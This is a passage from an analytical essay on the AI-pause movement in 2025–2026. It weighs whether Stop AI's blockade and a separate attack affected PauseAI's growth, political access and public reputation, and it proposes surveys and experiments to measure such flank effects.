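PauseAI kept growing after the threats of November 2025. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to an appeal by da Rui and Fournes. They were arriving faster than the organization as a whole could take them in, so PauseAI and Stop AI were unlikely to be competing for a fixed supply of volunteers. But the appeal includes no monthly figures from before the April attack, so the number of applicants is not enough to tell whether the attack put people off.

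Politicians continued to meet the moderates. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) lists PauseAI among its supporters, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organizations. PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional offices that spring for at least sixty of its supporters. These contacts are evidence that the November threats did little lasting damage. They are weaker evidence that the April attack did none, because most of them came before the attack or had probably been planned by then.

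None of these figures isolates a flank effect, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without Stop AI, and many other things were changing people's minds about AI. In early September 2026 Coxon's resignation caused an outcry. On September 10 Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, supported a pause. Amodei's essay followed two days later. If support for a pause rose that autumn, that would be weak evidence that Kaufmyn's blockade helped, just as the arrival of cruise missiles makes it hard to credit the Greenham women with CND's new members.

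Public support for a pause may also do little for the organizations that campaign for it. In the replies to da Rui and Fournes, a reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, said that its survey had found people in favor of slowing or pausing AI, but that they did not seem to want to associate with PauseAI. Fournes attributed this to a lack of reach rather than a bad reputation, and pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024. Both explanations are plausible, and a poll could help distinguish them by asking people first whether they had heard of PauseAI and then what they thought of it.

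The public may not see a contrast between PauseAI and Stop AI. On the day of the arrests at Anthropic's headquarters, police in New York arrested at least four people for blocking a door at the Nasdaq building. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), a group called Stop Funding Billionaires organized that protest, largely because it feared that Anthropic's shares would put ordinary people's pensions at risk. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that one anti-AI movement was behind both blockades.

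If activists announced a blockade in advance, researchers could test its effect as Social Change Lab did with the M25 protests. They would need to ask separately about Stop AI, PauseAI, PauseAI US and a pause itself. They could also run an experiment in which participants are randomly told about either one person's violence or an organized sit-in, because the attack on Altman's home and Kaufmyn's blockade may have affected PauseAI quite differently.
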